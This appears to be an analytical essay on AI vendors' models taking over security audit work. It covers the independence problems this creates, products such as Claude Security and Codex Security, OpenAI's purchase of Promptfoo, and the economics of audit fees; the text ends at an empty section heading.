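# Security audits by the vendor's own AI: prices, incentives and independence

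## What is a security audit, and what changes when the vendor's AI does it?

A security audit examines software, or the company that runs it, to establish how well it protects the data and systems that depend on it. Software companies usually commission these audits themselves and show the results to customers, insurers and regulators. AI vendors, the companies that build and sell AI models, now use their models to do part of this work on their customers' software and on their own.

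Buyers need audits because they can't see for themselves how secure a service is. A firm shopping for a payroll service can try the interface and compare prices, but it can't read the source code, see who holds the database password or find out whether anybody tests the backups. A year of use doesn't help much, because a badly secured service looks the same as a well secured one until someone breaks in. The seller knows more, but has a strong incentive to describe its security as good.

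In an audit, someone who is allowed to inspect a company, called the auditee, judges whether the company or its system meets stated criteria. The buyer and others rely on this judgement, which is called assurance. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the international rulebook for firms that issue certificates, a certificate is worth as much as the public trust that an impartial and competent outsider can create. ISO adds that because every audit relies on samples, no audit can guarantee that everything conforms.

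### Four audit products

Buyers mostly meet four kinds of security audit, and the arrangements behind them differ a good deal.

| | Code review | Penetration test | SOC 2 report | ISO 27001 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | Client and reviewer agree the scope | Client and tester agree the scope; some schemes fix the method | A committee of the US accountants' institute | The standards bodies ISO and IEC |
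| Who does the work | The company's own engineers, or a security firm | Usually a security firm | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| Who pays | The owner of the code | The owner of the system | The company under audit | The company under audit |
| Who vouches for the auditor | Mostly the auditor's reputation | A government or industry scheme, or nobody | Another accountant, every three years | A national accreditation body, if the certifier wants one |
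| What comes out | A list of flaws | A list of flaws, with the routes in | An opinion, with tests and results | A certificate |

In a code review, engineers read source code and look for mistakes that an attacker could use. A colleague may do it before new code goes live, or a security firm may do it for a fee. No outside body sets a pass mark, and a buyer judging a firm's reviewers has to rely mainly on the firm's credentials. The *Service definition document* (2026), a brochure for public-sector customers from the British security company Pen Test Partners, describes the firm as a founding member of CREST, an industry body that accredits testers, and lists its accreditations under government and Bank of England schemes. Such credentials apply to the firm, and mainly to its testing work, so a buyer can learn little from them about how carefully it read a particular program.

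A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find a system's flaws by breaking into it with a real attacker's tools and techniques. These tests can be closely supervised. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets the standard for tests of government systems and critical infrastructure, under the scheme described in its *CHECK penetration testing*. The customer signs the contract with the testing firm, but the NCSC can review the firm's work from outside that contract. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) explains that the centre vets the firms, samples their work at random through the year and requires them to send in their reports. The exception is for the most highly classified systems, where the customer keeps the report and must produce it on request. The NCSC still tells buyers not to treat membership as a guarantee, and it has not assessed whether any member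 can analyse specialist equipment such as industrial controls. Many commercial tests fall outside the scheme, as Pen Test Partners' *CHECK penetration testing* points out.

A SOC 2 report is a licensed accounting firm's report on a service company's security controls, such as its routines for limiting access, handling changes and responding to incidents. The firm uses criteria that belong to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A committee of the institute adopted them after public comment, according to AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). The fuller version of the report, Type 2, covers a period of time rather than a single date. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists its parts: the company's description of its own system, management's written assertion that the controls worked, the accountants' opinion on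 that assertion, and an account of each test and its result. The AICPA restricts the report to readers who know enough about the system to understand it.

One real report is modestly worded. ANS (2025), a British managed-services company, says its system description may help readers assess the risks of dealing with it, and describes controls designed to provide "reasonable assurance", the accountants' term for a high level of confidence short of certainty.

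The service company is the accountants' client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* says the accountants must set their own fee and stay independent of the client. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), an independent reviewer examines a firm's practice every three years and must include SOC 2 work in the sample if the firm does any. The review gives no assurance about any single report, so a buyer holding one SOC 2 report knows only that someone periodically reviews the accountant's system. AICPA can also act on complaints, and its *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice that AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about one compliance vendor.

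An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security as a whole. ISO helps write the standard but doesn't issue certificates. According to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, independent and mostly private certifiers do that, and a national accreditation body can check them against the 2015 rulebook. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO tells buyers that a certifier without it may still be reputable. NSF's *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, an American certifier's account of its own service, describes a three-year cycle with an audit every year. The audited company's management decides what the certificate covers, which may be a single business unit. The audit results in a certificate, whereas a SOC 2 report gives readers pages of tests they can question, a difference that arc42's *SOC 2* also notes.

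State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), a trade commentary, describes the same structure in SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the comparable schemes for payment cards and US government cloud services. One outside party writes the criteria, another applies them, somebody vouches for that assessor, and the buyer receives a document. The description is fair, though code reviews and ordinary commercial penetration tests have only parts of this structure. The commentary goes too far in claiming that the accounting firm has no stake in the result, because the auditee chooses and pays the firm (known as "auditee-pays"). ISO acknowledged in its 2015 rulebook that depending on a client's money can threaten a certifier's impartiality.

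ISO is much stricter about auditors who examine their own work, which it calls the self-review threat. A certifier may not certify its own wholly owned subsidiary or sell advice on building the kind of system it certifies. IAS (2021), an accreditation body, includes the ban on selling advice in its training slides. If a related company gave the advice, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years, according to European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality*. The older regime therefore tolerates an auditor whom the auditee pays, but tries hard to exclude one who helped to build the thing under audit. AI vendors run into the self-review rule more often than the payment rule.

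### First, second and third parties

The usual way of sorting audits is by who performs them. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, gives these definitions:

- First-party assessment is the work of the person or organisation that provides the thing under assessment, or that is itself under assessment.
- Second-party assessment is the work of somebody with a user's interest in it, such as a customer who sends an inspector to a supplier's factory.
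- Third-party assessment is the work of somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest either.

Two of ISO's notes matter for AI. The first is that an outsider's assessment is still first-party if the provider controls the outsider, as when a consultant carries out a company's internal audit. The second is that the labels don't depend on who signed the contract, so an accounting firm can be paid by the company it audits and still count as a third party.

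ISO also separates independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A certifier that no other organisation controls may still be biased by fear of losing its largest client. Accountants and economists generally use "auditor independence" to cover both, meaning freedom from interests and ties that would bias what an auditor looks for or reports.

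### Finding a flaw and giving an opinion

An audit combines two services that are easy to confuse, finding flaws and giving an opinion that outsiders may rely on. ISO's vocabulary separates them. Testing and auditing establish the facts, and someone then reviews those facts and reaches a decision. Attestation comes after that decision, and means issuing a statement that what was assessed meets its requirements. A first party's attestation is a "declaration" and a third party's is a "certification". A third party's attestation about an assessor is an "accreditation".

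The two services require very different amounts of trust. Somebody who finds a hole in a program can point to the line and supply the input that gets through, and the owner can rerun it to confirm. It hardly matters who found the hole or what they stood to gain. An opinion that a company's controls are adequate is largely a claim about what is absent, which the reader can't check in the same way. The reader has to trust that the auditor looked hard and would have reported bad news. A scan that finds nothing has the same weakness, because the code may be clean or the scan may be poor. A company that shows the empty result to its customers is using the output of a flaw-finding tool as if it were an auditor's opinion.

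*What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes one of the firm's clients, whose software contractor had produced its own "SOC 2." The document had a system description, a list of controls and management's assertion that all was well. It lacked an accountant's opinion, which the contractor could not write for itself and which was the one part that would have made the document useful to outsiders.

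AI has made it cheap to find flaws in software. On its product page *Claude Security*, Anthropic reports that the research behind its Claude-based code-scanning service found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, including some that experts had missed for decades. Outsiders can check such findings one by one.

It is much less clear whether AI has made opinions cheap. AI should reduce the labour cost of collecting and reading evidence, but the AICPA has not relaxed its other requirements. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the institute's Carl Mayes insists that accountants must stay competent, objective and independent whatever tools they use. The article also warns that SOC 2 engagements fall short of professional standards when they use identical risk assessments and testing procedures without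 regard to the client's particular risks. An accountant who signs carelessly can also lose their licence, whereas a model has no licence.

Buyers can already use AI to check open-source code themselves, which is a second-party assessment. They still need an auditor's opinion on most commercial software, because most commercial sellers don't hand over their source code and much of what SOC 2 covers isn't in the code. For example, scanning a payroll program's code won't show whether the company cancelled a departing engineer's password.

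### Three arrangements

Vendors' models enter audits in three ways, and each takes somebody out of the usual chain.

In a self-audit, a vendor's AI examines the vendor's own systems. Anthropic does this daily. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, its deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, writes that Claude produces about 80 percent of the code the company merges and is also a primary reviewer, while human engineers keep final approval. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* reports that the company runs its review tool on production code, including that of its programming product, Claude Code, and has caught real vulnerabilities this way. Help Net Security's *Claude Code scans, verifies, and patches code vulnerabilities* quotes the company calling Claude "extremely effective" at securing its systems, which, like the other two accounts,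 is the company's own statement.

Software companies have always reviewed their own code, and they should. But a self-audit has neither an outside assessor nor anyone to vouch for one. If the vendor's AI both writes and reviews the code, there is also no longer a separate colleague checking the work. This needn't worry a buyer as long as the vendor treats the result as internal housekeeping. It becomes a problem when the vendor presents the result as assurance, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it rated its GPT-6 Astra model under its own framework. In that case, no outsider wrote the criteria either. Rumman Chowdhury, who then led the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, had criticized this practice in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), saying that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

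In a supplier audit, a vendor's AI examines a customer's software, often software that the same vendor's model helped to write. Claude Security, for example, scans the customer's code, drafts a patch for each confirmed flaw and waits for the customer to approve it. This replaces the separate security firm that might otherwise have read the code, and removes any scheme that supervised that firm. In ISO's terms, the audit is first-party because the customer controls the scan. The classification is even clearer when the vendor's model also wrote the code, because ISO counts the designers of a thing among its first parties. The self-review rule bars certifiers from certifying procedures they drafted for a client. It covers management systems, not source code, so no vendor is breaking it, but the reason for the rule applies equally to source code.

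The third arrangement is an outside audit on the vendor's model, in which a separate firm uses a vendor's own model to audit that vendor's system. After a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI's agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is their account. Redwood Research thanked OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and for unusually high rate limits (caps on how much work a user may send to a model), which let the investigators get through the material quickly. A commenter on the report's LessWrong forum page objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with one of the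 models involved in the incident. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let them come back twice for more information.

In this arrangement, the assessor still has a separate name and makes its own judgements, but the auditee's product has replaced the assessor's staff who would once have read a thousand transcripts by hand. Accountants face a milder form of this problem. Journal of Accountancy warns SOC 2 auditors about contracts that make them pay a compliance-software company for access to the evidence, because they may not be able to get all the evidence the job requires. That company is not usually the one under audit, whereas at OpenAI the auditee controlled both the transcripts and how fast the investigators could read them.

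## How much audit work have AI vendors taken over, and why?

AI vendors have taken over much of the search for flaws in source code, but almost none of the work of issuing audit opinions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offer a service that reads a customer's code, tries to confirm suspected flaws and drafts a repair. None of these services produces anything like an accountant's opinion on a company's controls. The number of human reviewers they have displaced is less clear, because the vendors' published counts of customers and flaws don't show whether any customer cancelled an audit.

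### Anthropic's scanner

In August 2025 Anthropic added a command to Claude Code that searched for common security flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an ordinary input field. Developers had to run the command themselves. On 20 February 2026 the company launched Claude Code Security, which scans a whole codebase. The launch announcement, *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), contrasts it with static analysis, an older kind of automated scan that compares code with known patterns. Static analysis catches an exposed password but often misses a flaw in business logic, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice. Claude follows how data moves through the program and how its parts interact, as a human reviewer would.

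Investors reacted the same day. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes sharp selloffs across the cybersecurity industry and lists JFrog, which sells tools for managing software components, among the companies whose shares fell. The selloffs are weak evidence of lost audit work, because the product was then a limited preview, JFrog doesn't sell audits, and investors were betting on what later versions might do.

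On 30 April, after hundreds of organisations had tried the preview, Anthropic renamed the product Claude Security and opened it to all customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic learned from the preview that teams want "ongoing coverage, not one-off audits", according to its *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). The version released on 21 October therefore keeps scanning as the code changes. *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge* (Smith, 2026) reports that by December the scanner also worked inside pull requests, where teams decide whether to accept new code.

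A customer now connects up to eight code repositories to a project. Claude reads them and writes a threat model, a document describing who might attack the system, how they could reach it and which risks the company accepts. It then runs a deep first scan, followed by lighter scans of later changes. Claude tries to disprove each suspected flaw before reporting it. Each report gives the flaw's location and severity, how an attacker would exploit it and a suggested fix. People approve the patches and can correct the threat model and dismiss findings.

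These last two powers matter a lot if anyone wants to use the results as assurance. According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude Security*, Claude relies on the threat model to decide what to flag and how to rate it. The customer can rewrite that model and exclude folders from the scan. A finding that the customer dismisses stays closed even if a later scan detects the same problem. All this is sensible for an engineering team. In *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes the security director of Vanta, a compliance-software company, who says that the findings matched the firm's priorities once it had written its own risk policy into the threat model. But this lets the company under examination set part of the standard, which in SOC 2 is the job of a committee of accountants. An outsider looking at a clean result would need to know what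 the customer had ruled out.

The outsider would also need a reliable history, but the existing one is incomplete. When Anthropic moved projects to the new version, it copied the findings but not the date the scanner first found each flaw or the name of whoever dismissed it. It retired the old version on 23 November, and customers can no longer open it. Unless a company exported those two facts in time, an auditor would lack them when trying to work out how long the company had left a known flaw unfixed. Repeating the scan wouldn't settle the matter, because Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can return different results.

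The hosted product is designed for first-party assessment, and Anthropic's terms also limit it to that use. Customers may scan only code that their company owns. The terms exclude third parties' code, including open-source projects that aren't part of the customer's own codebase. A bank can't use the service to scan a supplier's payroll program, even if the supplier hands over the source.

### OpenAI and Google

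OpenAI's product began in October 2025 as Aardvark, a research agent that a small group of customers tested. Like Claude Security, it wrote a threat model and then examined each commit, or saved change to the code. It also tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack does no harm. On 6 March 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI released its successor, Codex Security. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) reported that Codex Security generates proof-of-concept exploits, or small working attacks. This takes it some way towards penetration testing, though it attacks a copy of the system rather than the live one.

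OpenAI's developer documentation, *Codex Security*, says the tool gives customers ranked findings with evidence and suggested patches. People can inspect and edit the threat model, and the tool doesn't change code on its own. On its help page, OpenAI tells customers to put the patches through their normal review and also recommends checking them with Codex Code Review, another OpenAI tool. If a customer follows this advice with little human effort, OpenAI's models may find the flaw, write the patch and approve it.

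OpenAI has since built a product line around the scanner. In July it released the source code of a command-line version, though the scanning still depended on OpenAI's restricted service. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, called this a land grab in application security. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*, reported that OpenAI made the cloud version always-on in September. By late November, OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* also listed Daybreak Red, a programme that gives approved users specialised models for authorised penetration tests. OpenAI doesn't conduct the tests itself under this programme.

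Google revealed CodeMender in October 2025 as an internal DeepMind project and opened it to business customers in preview on 21 July 2026 (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026, *Now in preview*). It combines a language model with prompts, tools and control software that specialise it in finding, verifying and fixing flaws, according to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*. Google emphasises fixing more than finding. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Google product director Clemens Viernickel says that finding a vulnerability now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving the patch takes 20 to 70 days.

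### How well the scanners work

The scanners have quickly become very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. The company adds that maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, used to receive mostly worthless reports from AI and now receive good ones.

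Projects have acted on the results. Ticong (2026) reported that Claude found 493 security issues across 25 open-source projects, including protections that had been silently switched off. Some of these findings led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days of testing and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is about one critical finding per 1,500 commits. Several of OpenAI's discoveries, including some in the encryption programs GnuPG and GnuTLS, are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

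According to Anthropic figures reported in KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026), thousands of organisations used Claude Security to find over a million vulnerabilities between April and October. The count doesn't show how many of those flaws mattered to customers or how many the customers fixed. In its own scans of important software, Anthropic collected over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months but had enough staff to review only about 6,000 by hand, leaving roughly four in five unreviewed.

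Human checking has become the scarce part of audit work, and OpenAI has turned to an outside security firm, Trail of Bits, for some of it. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme covers more than 30 open-source projects, including cURL, Go and Python. In this programme, the firm's engineers confirm the reported flaws, remove duplicates and reassess severity before maintainers see the final result, according to TestingCatalog. At least here, AI has moved human auditors to a later stage of the job and probably given them more to do.

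Even a count of repairs can mislead. OpenAI recently used its newest cyber models to audit its own systems, in a sprint involving more than 250 people. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts the urgent and high-priority findings that staff marked as completed or resolved over five weeks, but cautions that a completed entry does not show that anyone independently verified the repair.

None of these counts measures how many flaws the scanners miss. CyberGym gives a partial answer, since a score of 85 percent means the models missed up to 15 percent of the flaws in the test, but those flaws were already known.

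*Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on surveys of about 450 security professionals by Cobalt, which sells human-led penetration tests. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, and 78 percent of respondents said fully automated scanners had missed critical vulnerabilities. These results suit Cobalt's business. Its security chief, Andrew Obadiaru, also said that unguided tools of the Mythos class would produce even more false alarms and misses than existing scanners. The surveys can't support his prediction, because they covered tools that respondents had already used, and the CyberGym results suggest the opposite.

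The headline about collapsing trust also overstates Cobalt's findings. Sole reliance on automation fell, but the share of organisations using it for low-risk systems rose by 22 percentage points to 47 percent. The share preferring a hybrid approach, in which people support the AI, also rose by 22 points to 47 percent. Even if Cobalt's figures somewhat favour Cobalt, they suggest that buyers are using AI for more of their testing but no longer trust it to do the whole job. Anthropic, itself a vendor, likewise warns on its product page that Claude can make mistakes and that people should review its patches.

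### Why the vendors want this work

The most obvious motive is to sell more coding agents. These agents produce changes faster than people can review them, and a company that can't review the code safely has less reason to buy them. OpenAI made this argument when it launched Codex Security, calling security review an increasingly critical bottleneck. An AI reviewer removes the bottleneck, and the vendor earns money from both writing and reviewing the code.

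The vendors also bundle the security product, selling it with another product or only to people who already have that other product. Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan and, for each user, a seat that includes Claude Code. Its "Fix" button opens Claude Code. Anthropic charges for tokens, the small units of text by which vendors bill for their models, and adds no platform fee. Until the end of 2026, eligible customers also get up to $25,000 a month in free credits for two months. An independent security firm that gave its reviews away would have no coding product through which to recover the cost.

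OpenAI offers Codex Security to customers on its paid ChatGPT plans and bills the cloud version by the token. Scanning pauses if the customer's funds run out, which would be odd for an audit, though a buyer might mistake the service for one. Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* warns security chiefs that reports of AI budgets running out in a day are common. OpenAI has also promised defenders $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. This may well protect organisations that could not otherwise afford the tools, and it will also get many of them used to OpenAI's products.

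Google sells CodeMender through its own AI platforms. The Stack noted at the July launch that Google called the tool "model-agnostic", meaning it could work with any vendor's model, although it ran only on Google's Gemini models at the time.

Some independent firms also bundle AI vendors' models into their services. Anthropic's partners include the accounting firms Deloitte and PwC, which help clients install security services built on Claude, and security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which build Claude into their own products. Forrester's list of OpenAI's partners includes Trail of Bits, Snyk and Tenable. A buyer who hires another firm instead of using the vendor's own scanner may still be paying for the vendor's model.

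Access to customers' code also attracts vendors, though its value is harder to estimate. To use the full service, a company gives the vendor its source code, a description of how it runs its systems and a list of the risks it has accepted. Anthropic does not offer zero data retention (keeping none of the customer's data) for the hosted version of Claude Security, and says it may retain data where the law requires this or to deal with misuse. Customers who need zero retention can use a plugin instead, but they lose the scans by the Mythos models, Anthropic's strongest for security work. Not every scanner needs to keep code; IT Brief New Zealand reports that CodeMender retains none and can run in a sandbox that the customer manages.

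A vendor can profit from this access even without training a model on customers' code. Over time, a customer's staff correct the threat model and record why they dismissed hundreds of findings. A company that switched to another scanner could export the findings, but would have to rebuild much of the threat model and the recorded reasons. I expect this to do more to keep customers from switching than the scanning itself, which competitors can match.

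Fear is another reason vendors have taken on audit work. Anthropic told customers in April that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on it, and OpenAI speaks of a narrowing "defender's window". These warnings are reasonable, and Anthropic's free scans for open-source projects suggest that it takes its own seriously. But the vendors' models are part of the danger, and the vendors now also sell protection against it. Buyers also worry about the AI products themselves, and OpenAI responded by buying a company that tests them.

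### OpenAI buys a tester

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. The company makes software for testing language models and the agents built on them. Its open-source tools let developers compare models and run red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to try to make it misbehave. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo by early 2026, according to an OpenAI figure reported in TechInformed.

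On 9 March 2026, three days after launching Codex Security, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running "AI coworkers". The companies did not disclose the price. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives a valuation of $86 million after a July 2025 funding round, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. Both cite the data company PitchBook. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) described the deal as part of a push to help corporate customers reduce the risks of deploying AI.

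The argument for the purchase is that it will lead to more testing. Many companies that would never look for a separate testing tool will run one that comes with the platform they use to build their agents. OpenAI also promised clear records to support oversight, and auditors could use these later. More testing is needed. In Cobalt's figures, nearly one in three findings from penetration tests of AI systems was high-risk, 2.7 times the average for conventional software, and companies had fixed only 38 percent of the flaws found in language models. Cobalt has an interest here too, but almost everybody would benefit from a tool that found such flaws before an agent went live.

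The objection to OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is that a neutral tester now belongs to a company whose products it tests. Suppose an insurer uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and one from Anthropic. Before the purchase, Promptfoo had no stake in which model the insurer chose. OpenAI does, and it can decide which attacks the standard test includes, which weaknesses the developers work on next and how prominently a bad score appears. In ISO's terms, a test of OpenAI's model by Promptfoo's staff becomes first-party. The objection would hold even if OpenAI left every test unchanged, because customers would have a new reason to wonder whether the tests were impartial.

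A decent reply is that Promptfoo mainly made tools and never gave opinions as an accounting firm does. Customers ran the tests on their own systems and saw the results themselves. The core software is open source, so a suspicious customer can inspect the tests, add harsher ones or keep using an old copy.

This reply works for the flaws that Promptfoo finds, but a clean result depends on who chose the attacks, and most customers won't read the source code to check that choice. New attacks on language models also appear all the time, so an old copy of the software soon becomes less useful. The people who decide which new attacks to add to the tests now work for OpenAI.

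## What happens to the price of an audit when AI does the work?

The price of an audit should fall, but by much less than the cost of looking for flaws. Clients also pay for other work, some of which may cost more as AI produces more findings to check. So far, sellers of AI penetration tests charge about as much as the cheapest human testers. When the accounting firm KPMG demanded a share of its own auditor's savings from AI, the auditor lowered its fee by 14 percent.

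### What the fee pays for

The accounting economist Dan Simunic set out the standard model of audit fees in *The Pricing of Audit Services* (1980), which asked whether the largest accounting firms were charging monopoly prices. With a term added for margin, the model is:

Fee = (*c* × *q*) + (*d* × *θ*) + *m*

Here *c* is the cost of one unit of audit work, including a normal profit, and *q* is the amount of work. The second part is expected liability, where *d* is the loss that people may suffer by relying on the audit and *θ* is the chance that the auditor has to pay for it. In a competitive market the fee covers only these two parts. An auditor with market power or a valuable name can also charge a margin, *m*.

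AI mainly reduces *c*, the auditor's cost per unit of work. The fee won't fall in proportion, because the amount of work also changes. In Simunic's model, extra work lowers expected liability, so an auditor keeps working until another hour costs more than it saves in expected liability. If AI makes an hour's worth of searching almost free, the auditor should search much more. The client then gets part of the benefit as a more thorough audit instead of a lower bill.

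AI could raise or lower an auditor's expected liability. An auditor who misses fewer flaws should face fewer claims. But a client's lawyer could ask why the auditor missed something that a few dollars of computing would have found, and a court might start to treat AI search as part of reasonable care. In the early 1990s, liability cost the largest American accounting firms around 10 percent of their accounting and auditing revenue. Security firms commonly limit their liability by contract, so it probably costs them a smaller share of revenue.

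### A $600,000 example

Trail of Bits, the security firm that checks findings for OpenAI's open-source programme, once published a price quote. The prospective client was Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, whose token holders vote on how to spend its funds. Trail of Bits offered 24 engineer-weeks over six months at $25,000 each, or $600,000 in total, in its application, *Arbitrum Research & Development Collective*.

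Trail of Bits had used that rate before. An earlier *Proposal* for an "Arbitrum Coalition" priced 32 of the firm's engineer-weeks at $800,000, or $25,000 each, which the crypto news site DL News calculated as $625 an hour. In a later application, the firm asked for $700 an hour. Other auditors may charge somewhat less, since a funding proposal on the governance site Goverland describes about $20,000 per auditor per week as not uncommon.

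Suppose that 70 percent of the $600,000 pays for people to search for flaws, and that AI cuts this cost by 95 percent:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search labour | $420,000 | $21,000 |
| Everything else | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Fee | $600,000 | $201,000 |

The client saves two-thirds but still pays about $201,000. These shares are illustrative because Trail of Bits didn't publish a breakdown. The new price depends heavily on search labour's share of the fee. It is $315,000 if that share is half and $87,000 if it is 90 percent. Further improvements in AI would make much less difference, because raising the cut in search costs from 95 to 99 percent would save only another $16,800.

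For this contract, 70 percent is probably too high. The firm also promised to build tools, publish educational material and write invariants, which are rules that a program must never break. Its later application also lists a project manager, a kickoff call, weekly calls, technical editors who check every report, and a review of the client's repairs for each review. AI can reduce some of these costs too, particularly editing, so the $180,000 isn't fixed.

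The fee could also rise. Suppose $60,000 of the $201,000 pays for engineers to confirm the findings and explain them to the client. If AI triples the number of findings that need this work, and each takes as long as before, the fee rises to $321,000.

### KPMG asks for a discount

The example assumes that the auditor passes all its savings on to the client. KPMG's experience with its own auditor suggests that clients may have to negotiate for them. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* describes talks in 2025 between KPMG International, the umbrella body for KPMG's national firms, and its auditor, Grant Thornton UK. According to people familiar with the talks, KPMG argued that AI should make the audit cheaper and threatened to switch auditors unless the fee came down significantly. KPMG International paid $357,000 for the 2025 audit, down from $416,000 the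 year before.

This was an audit of financial accounts, but the bargaining would be similar for a security audit. AI probably doesn't explain the whole 14 percent. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton, after several years, knew them well enough to work faster. Exchange rates also distort the figure, because the accounts give the fee in dollars and KPMG would have paid it in sterling.

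KPMG sounded less confident about savings when it spoke as a seller of audits. It told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that developing and running AI systems can add costs, and that AI's most likely effect on audits would be better quality. Grant Thornton replied that its fees cover people and technology, and that pricing might change as these do. Few other clients seem to have won similar cuts. A survey published by Ideagen Audit Analytics in November 2025 found that average audit fees had risen in every European country but one.

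KPMG was an unusual buyer because it knows what an audit costs to produce and could credibly threaten to leave. A small software company buying its first penetration test has neither advantage, so it will depend more on competition between sellers.

### What sellers charge now

Most of the available prices for security audits come from sellers, who usually have a product to recommend. Synack's *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?* gives an average of $18,300 for a human penetration test. Veiseh (2025), in *How Much Does a Pentest Cost in 2026?*, puts most manual tests at $15,000 to $75,000 and warns that some sellers market automated scans costing $2,000 to $10,000 as penetration tests. Invadel's *Penetration Testing Company* advertises tests by its own senior staff, with a free retest, from $4,000, which is below Veiseh's range for manual tests.

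Penetrify, which sells AI security tests, lists its own service alongside two competitors, XBOW and Intruder, in *Category pricing*. Its *Penetration Testing Cost* compares AI subscriptions with several kinds of human test. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing* (2026) collects quotes from 2025 and early 2026 for reviews of smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

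| Service | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI penetration test, Intruder | From $3,500 | Penetrify |
| AI penetration test, XBOW | $4,000 for a simple application, $8,000 for a complex one | Penetrify |
| AI testing subscription, Penetrify | $960 to $72,000 a year, retests included | Penetrify |
| Human penetration test, cheapest | From $4,000 | Invadel |
| Human penetration test, most | $15,000 to $75,000 | Veiseh |
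| Human red-team exercise | $75,000 to $150,000 or more | Penetrify |
| Manual retest after repairs | $2,000 to $8,000 | Penetrify |
| Smart-contract audit, most financial applications | $25,000 to $100,000 | Sherlock |
| Smart-contract re-audit after repairs | $5,000 to $20,000 | Sherlock |

XBOW and Invadel start at the same price per test, which suggests that AI sellers set their prices partly by what human testers charge. AI may still save money, because the two companies' tests may differ greatly in scope and depth. The subscriptions offer a clearer saving to a company that tests often, because many human testers charge extra for a retest.

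Sherlock found quotes from $15,000 to $150,000 for functionally similar smart-contract work, so a buyer may save more by shopping around than by switching to AI. Some of the variation comes from a shortage of specialists. Auditors charge 25 to 40 percent more for programs written in Rust, and often around twice the usual price for zero-knowledge circuits, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. AI might narrow these premiums if models can read the rarer languages as well as the common ones.

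Published figures for actual payments are rarer than quotes. *Arbitrum Security Program*, a report on a scheme that subsidises audits for young projects, gives an average price of $50,706 for 18 completed audits, compared with what it calls an industry average of $70,000. The auditors found 385 vulnerabilities, 53 of them critical or high-severity. That is about $17,000 per serious flaw, ignoring the value of everything else in the reports.

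SOC 2 fees are harder to compare because accounting firms seldom publish them. As a rough estimate, a small software company could expect to pay in the low tens of thousands of dollars in the first half of the 2020s.

### A break-in for $168

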